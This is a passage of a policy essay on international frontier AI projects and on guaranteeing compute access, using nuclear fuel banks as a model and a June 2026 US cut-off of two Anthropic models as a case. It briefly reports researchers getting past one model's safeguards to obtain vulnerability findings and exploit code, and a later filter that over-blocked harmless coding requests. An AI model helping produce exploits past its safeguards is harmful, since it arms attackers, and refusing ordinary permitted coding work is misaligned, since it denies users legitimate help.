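CERN is a poor precedent for a joint frontier AI project. Its physicists study particles and publish their results, so scientists from rival countries can work together without giving away military secrets. A frontier AI project would hold model weights that a thief could copy and run. For this reason, Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, concludes from CERN's unusual history that an AI version is unlikely to work. He prefers a panel that would review the evidence at fixed intervals, as the IPCC does for climate science.

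Most proponents accept that part of the work would have to be secret. Petropoulos and colleagues would separate open research from in-house research. Belfield uses the F-35 fighter programme as a model instead of CERN. Allies in that programme shared the costs and received different levels of access. The programme shows that allies can develop sensitive technology together, though Belfield admits that it is notorious for delays and overruns.

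Secrecy makes the choice of host more important, because whoever controls the site can copy the weights or shut the machines down. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but a small host might struggle to resist pressure from either. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies. The US government would have the greatest access and make the main decisions after consulting the allies.

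Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the atomic bomb after the war. An ally asked to merge its own AI programme into the partnership would therefore have good reason to insist on holding the model weights in its own country.

The middle-power plans reduce this risk by using several sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train the same model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Belfield warns that spreading the work out also costs more and makes it harder to protect.

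### Whether the leading states would take part

MAGIC could not enforce a worldwide ban without the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, though they imagine that the United States and a few others might start with national bans. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that political agreement has to come first, and notes that the EU passed its AI Act with some technical thresholds still undefined. This is a serious objection to MAGIC, which would have nothing to enforce until governments agreed, but a weaker one to a project that would add another developer without banning others.

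Belfield's proposal requires only the United States and its allies. He argues that the United States would gain from sharing the enormous costs and from access to Dutch and East Asian chip technology. The cost argument has weakened since he made it in 2024. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so the United States hardly needs allied money to stay at the frontier. The allies' chip technology gives them more leverage than their money does. Belfield ranks the partnership below a private or a purely national project on feasibility, but first on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria.

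A middle-power project could go ahead without the United States as a member, but it would need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the partnership they propose could keep buying them. Leicht expects the US government to object once the project looks likely to succeed, and proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on. He admits that this is very risky, because the coalition would use some of its strongest leverage to protect the project instead of securing access. At least until its chips were installed, the project would depend on the United States as a supplier, just as countries that import finished models do.

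### Cost and the value of second place

The CERN for AI budget looks small compared with American spending. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership need not match that spending, and cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built models not far behind the frontier for less money. Leicht agrees that a new project could spend less at first because it would not have to serve billions of users. But he points out that the low figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out the earlier experiments. His budget is the more realistic guide to what staying at the frontier would cost. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

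They also disagree about what a project would be worth if it fell short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think it would still leave its members with researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht argues that a model some months behind the frontier solves nothing, because it would not make up for losing access to the best American models if the United States restricts them, and importing those models is cheaper if it does not.

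This leaves out short or partial cut-offs, like the one in June. A somewhat older model under the members' own control could keep hospitals and public offices running until service resumed, even if it could not match the newest American system in cyber defence. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Leicht does have an alternative, though, as Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could even lead.

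### Effects on a race

A project that replaced all others would end the race among its members, but Belfield's proposed partnership would exclude China. He argues that a clear lead would give the partnership time to test its models properly. A surprise attack would also be harder to plan in secret with so many governments and companies involved, and the partnership could show China some of its risk assessments. China might still see the partnership as a more effective version of the export controls that already hold it back, and Belfield accepts that it could feel threatened.

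Adding another project has less obvious effects. Ho and colleagues suggest that a technically strong, neutral coalition could calm a race by making it less harmful for any one state to fall behind. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in their modelling that helping a lagging competitor catch up can make disaster more likely when hostility is moderate. Much would depend on how the project released its models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a follower published its models four months behind the frontier, the United States would have only those four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had the same capabilities.

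Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and push other developers to improve their conduct. That is plausible as long as the project can set its own pace. Leicht's version could not, because its purpose is to keep up with the American companies, and a long pause for safety would defeat that purpose.

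## Whether access to compute can be guaranteed like reactor fuel

Few countries could build or join a frontier project soon, so most will depend on a supplier's promise of access for some years. Buyers of reactor fuel also worry that suppliers will cut them off, and the IAEA's Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) Bank keeps a stock that no supplier can withdraw. Ho and colleagues named that bank as a model for distributing AI. But chips lose value much faster than uranium, and most foreign users of frontier AI receive a service, which they cannot stockpile.

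### Stockpiling chips

Uranium stores very well. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits in a reactor, has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the low-enriched uranium that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 will still make good fuel in the 2040s if the operators maintain the cylinders. A reactor's fuel needs also hardly change, so a stock that covers three reloads now will still cover three then.

A fixed stock of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's total as others add more. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose an international body held 1 percent of that capacity and bought nothing more. At that rate of growth, its share would fall to 0.22 percent after one year (1 ÷ 4.6) and 0.05 percent after two.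 To stay at 1 percent, the body would have to add 3.6 times its original reserve in the first year and almost 17 times in the second.

Lower estimates of growth give a milder result. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts the year's growth in raw computing capacity at 2.6 times, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an average of about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

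| Measure | Growth in a year | Share left after one year | Share left after two years | Purchases needed in the first year, as a multiple of the original reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 0.22% | 0.05% | 3.6 |
| Total computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 0.30% | 0.09% | 2.3 |
| Raw computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 0.38% | 0.15% | 1.6 |

The cost would rise more slowly than these multiples, since newer chips do more work per dollar. Even so, donors to a chip bank would have to keep paying for as long as they wanted it to stay current, whereas the LEU Bank's donors paid once.

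Whether reserved chips need to keep up with growth in the world's computing capacity depends on what the supplier has promised. An old chip does the same work it did when new until it fails. If a government only wants enough capacity to run its tax office's translation system through a two-year dispute, growth elsewhere makes no difference, and more efficient models may even let the same chips do more. The LEU Bank makes a similarly modest promise, since it can keep one reactor running. Growth elsewhere weakens the guarantee only if the supplier has promised parity, meaning a constant share of the world's capacity or continued use of the best models. A state that gave up a serious frontier programme would probably want parity, because that is roughly what it gave up.

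Belfield draws the opposite lesson from the same fact, arguing that withholding new chips is an effective way to enforce an agreement because a country cannot rely on chips it bought years earlier to get through an embargo. That seems right for a state trying to reach the frontier, but a state that has kept its promise would also be unable to get through a wrongful embargo.

A chip bank would have two further problems. Unlike stored uranium, chips would lose most of their useful life if they sat idle. The bank would do better to rent them out and reclaim them when a member lost its supply, although the renters would then lose access themselves. The bank would also have few suppliers, because few companies make advanced chips. American export rules can continue to apply to a chip after its sale, much as suppliers' conditions (known as "flags") stay attached to uranium. A neutral owner might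 therefore still need the US government's consent to help a member that the US had cut off.

### What the recipient keeps

Shipping chips is only one way to provide access. Whatever form access takes, a government considering a restraint pledge would want to know what it would still have if the supplier stopped without good reason, and the supplier would want to know what the recipient would still have if it broke the pledge.

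| Form of access | If the supplier stops | If the recipient breaks its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Chips that run until they fail, with no replacements | The same chips, which it could turn to training |
| Rented cloud computing | Its own data and software, but nothing to run them on | The same, and any model it trained and copied out beforehand |
| API access | Output it has already saved | The same, and any model it trained on that output |
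| Model weights | A working copy that slowly goes out of date, if it has enough chips | The same copy, which it could alter |

The two columns are nearly identical, so an honest state could lose whatever a cheating one would lose. This is the design problem in O'Keefe's plan. API access is the safest form for the supplier but gives the recipient the weakest guarantee, and the reverse is true of model weights. Remote controls on chips, which Belfield's plan would eventually include, only make shipped chips more like rented ones, because someone outside the country can then stop them from working.

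This problem is less severe for reactor fuel because a reactor uses it up. A delivered load lasts a year or two, which gives an honest state time to find another supplier without giving a dishonest one a lasting supply. The closest equivalent for compute is a modest shipment of chips, which could keep public services running during a dispute and would become less useful for frontier development every year. But low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, whereas the owner of the chips can start training a model on them at once. The supplier would therefore have to keep the shipment small compared with a frontier cluster.

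### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly API access can end. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only through a programme called Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws.

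Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the cut-off, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

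The order, an export control directive, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

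Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also says that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI standards centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

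Access was restored in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos again to a group of them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

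When users got the service back, it blocked more harmless coding requests, because Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A buyer can check low-enriched uranium against a specification on delivery, but a provider can change a model behind an API at any time. A guarantee would therefore have to specify how good the service must be, as well as require that it continue.

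The episode fits the nuclear comparison poorly because no foreign customer had done anything wrong. Fuel assurances protect a buyer against a supplier with political motives, and the AI plans let the supplier punish a member that breaks the rules. Here the government acted because it thought the product itself was unsafe. Few governments would sign an access guarantee without a national security exception, and such an exception would have covered the June directive. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped either, because the company wanted to keep serving its customers.

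Still, the cut-off lasted less than three weeks and affected only two models from one company. A foreign hospital that relied on an older Claude model would not have noticed it. It most hurt customers who needed the newest capabilities, especially organisations defending networks against attackers who might soon have similar tools. The June 2026 cut-off is therefore good evidence that Washington can and will withdraw the best models from its allies without notice, but much weaker evidence about a long or complete embargo.

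### The "trusted partners" talks

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were off. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models, which the G7 Research Group describes as the first of its kind. French president Emmanuel Macron led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that these partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

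Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the idea as a compromise, since Washington did not want to open its best models to everyone but could not shut out its allies entirely. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, appealed to "mutual interest" and pointed out that the two sides' financial systems are interconnected. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said more bluntly that week, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

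The G7 summit did not produce a guarantee of access to compute. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI and a group of cyber experts to share more information, but they did not mention a scheme for access. Their call for all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a passage mainly about energy.

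Macron also announced a "platform" on which some democracies would define standards, and the G7 planned a ministerial meeting in September to shape it, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). A decision in Washington brought the models back before then. At the end of October, Winter-Levy and co-authors still described tiered access as something American allies might lobby for, so the talks had probably not produced a working scheme. Unlike the nuclear bargain, the scheme the leaders discussed would have rewarded countries for being trusted allies, and the reports of the talks do not mention any promise to forgo frontier development.

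Britain is probably the best-placed ally, but it soon found that its access was conditional too. Its AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities before their release. By late September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to an 11 October Telegraph article, the administration had dropped the request. This was the second policy change within weeks, and nothing appears to prevent another.

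### What a country can do without a guarantee

One response is to host data centres for American companies and ask for access in return. Norway and the UAE already have such projects with OpenAI. A host gains some leverage, because the company would not want to lose the building or its electricity supply. But the host does not gain control of the models. The June directive applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so a Norwegian would have lost access to Fable even if the model had been running in Norway. And because most of the world's computing power is inside the United States, the US government could risk a dispute with almost any single host.

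Winter-Levy and co-authors put more weight on the supply chain. They advise middle powers to find a position in it, or some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think this would be useful in almost every future they consider. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a success. Taiwan's example also shows that such a position can take a long time to build, and most countries have nothing comparable.

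Leverage did not prevent the June cut-off. The EU could have threatened to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, yet EU citizens lost access along with everyone else. The EU responded quietly and asked for closer cooperation. This was sensible, since withholding the machines would have been a huge escalation over two models that returned within weeks. Such leverage probably works better against a long, deliberate embargo than against a sudden security decision.

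The remaining option is to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. No government can recall a copy already running on another country's machines. Some countries already prefer China's open models, according to Chatham House, though they still depend on Chinese companies to publish new ones.

Such a country misses what the Carnegie article calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, an access guarantee is worth little, because the premium is all it protects. In the earlier invented example, a kept promise was worth 100, a broken one left the state 40 worse off, and a state with no programme of its own needed 29 percent confidence in the supplier to gain by pledging. Suppose that open models already give this state 80 without a pledge, and that it could go back to them after a cut-off but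 would still be 40 worse off for having pledged. A kept promise now adds only 20, so the state needs 67 percent confidence.

A large premium makes the guarantee more valuable to other countries but also harder to trust, because Washington would have more reason to break it. Winter-Levy and co-authors describe a "Chokepoint World", in which AI advances fast and one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. The United States would then be able to restrict access to those systems and have an incentive to do so. They expect national security agencies to push for restrictions as models become more useful for cyberattacks and war.

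The premium also differs by task. A model several months old can translate documents or summarise medical records well, but a cyber defender has to keep up with the attacker. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Even so, they are already dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. A country without the best defensive models would face attackers who could download a tool like that, so parity matters for cyber defence, and a substitute helps least there.

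### Making the promise firmer

A neutral body could hold a reserve of computing capacity, as the IAEA holds uranium. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a "compute bank" as a way to monitor users, not as insurance. An insurance reserve would need only enough capacity for essential services. It would also need models to run, and open-weight models are the obvious candidates because states can run them without a supplier's permission.

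Several plans would put capacity in the recipient's own country. Belfield's partnership could send model weights to a licensed national body. The European Commission has announced large computing sites called "gigafactories" to give the region "sovereign access to computing power", according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). This investment would not guarantee access, since Europe still has to buy most of the chips, but it would leave Europe with working machines if sales stopped.

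Escrow would be a more ambitious solution. The developer would deposit its model weights with a trusted third party, which would release them to the recipient only if the supplier stopped service without an agreed reason. A compliant state could then keep the model, while one that broke its pledge would get nothing, which none of the forms of access in the table can achieve. None of the main bargain proposals appears to include such an arrangement. The third party would become a prime target for thieves, and the developer would have to deposit every new version. A recipient could also run the weights without the developer's filters. Such filters were much of what separated Fable from Mythos, which shared an underlying model, so anyone who ran Fable's weights without them would have something close to Mythos.

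Supplier governments could also limit their own discretion, as Britain offered to do for nuclear fuel by committing in advance to grant export licences. For AI, a government might agree to give notice before cutting off access, or to keep the previous generation of models available while it investigated a fault in the newest. The US government would probably resist a notice requirement, since it acted in June on what it considered an urgent danger. A commitment to keep older models available would not have constrained it that month, because its directive did not restrict Anthropic's older models.
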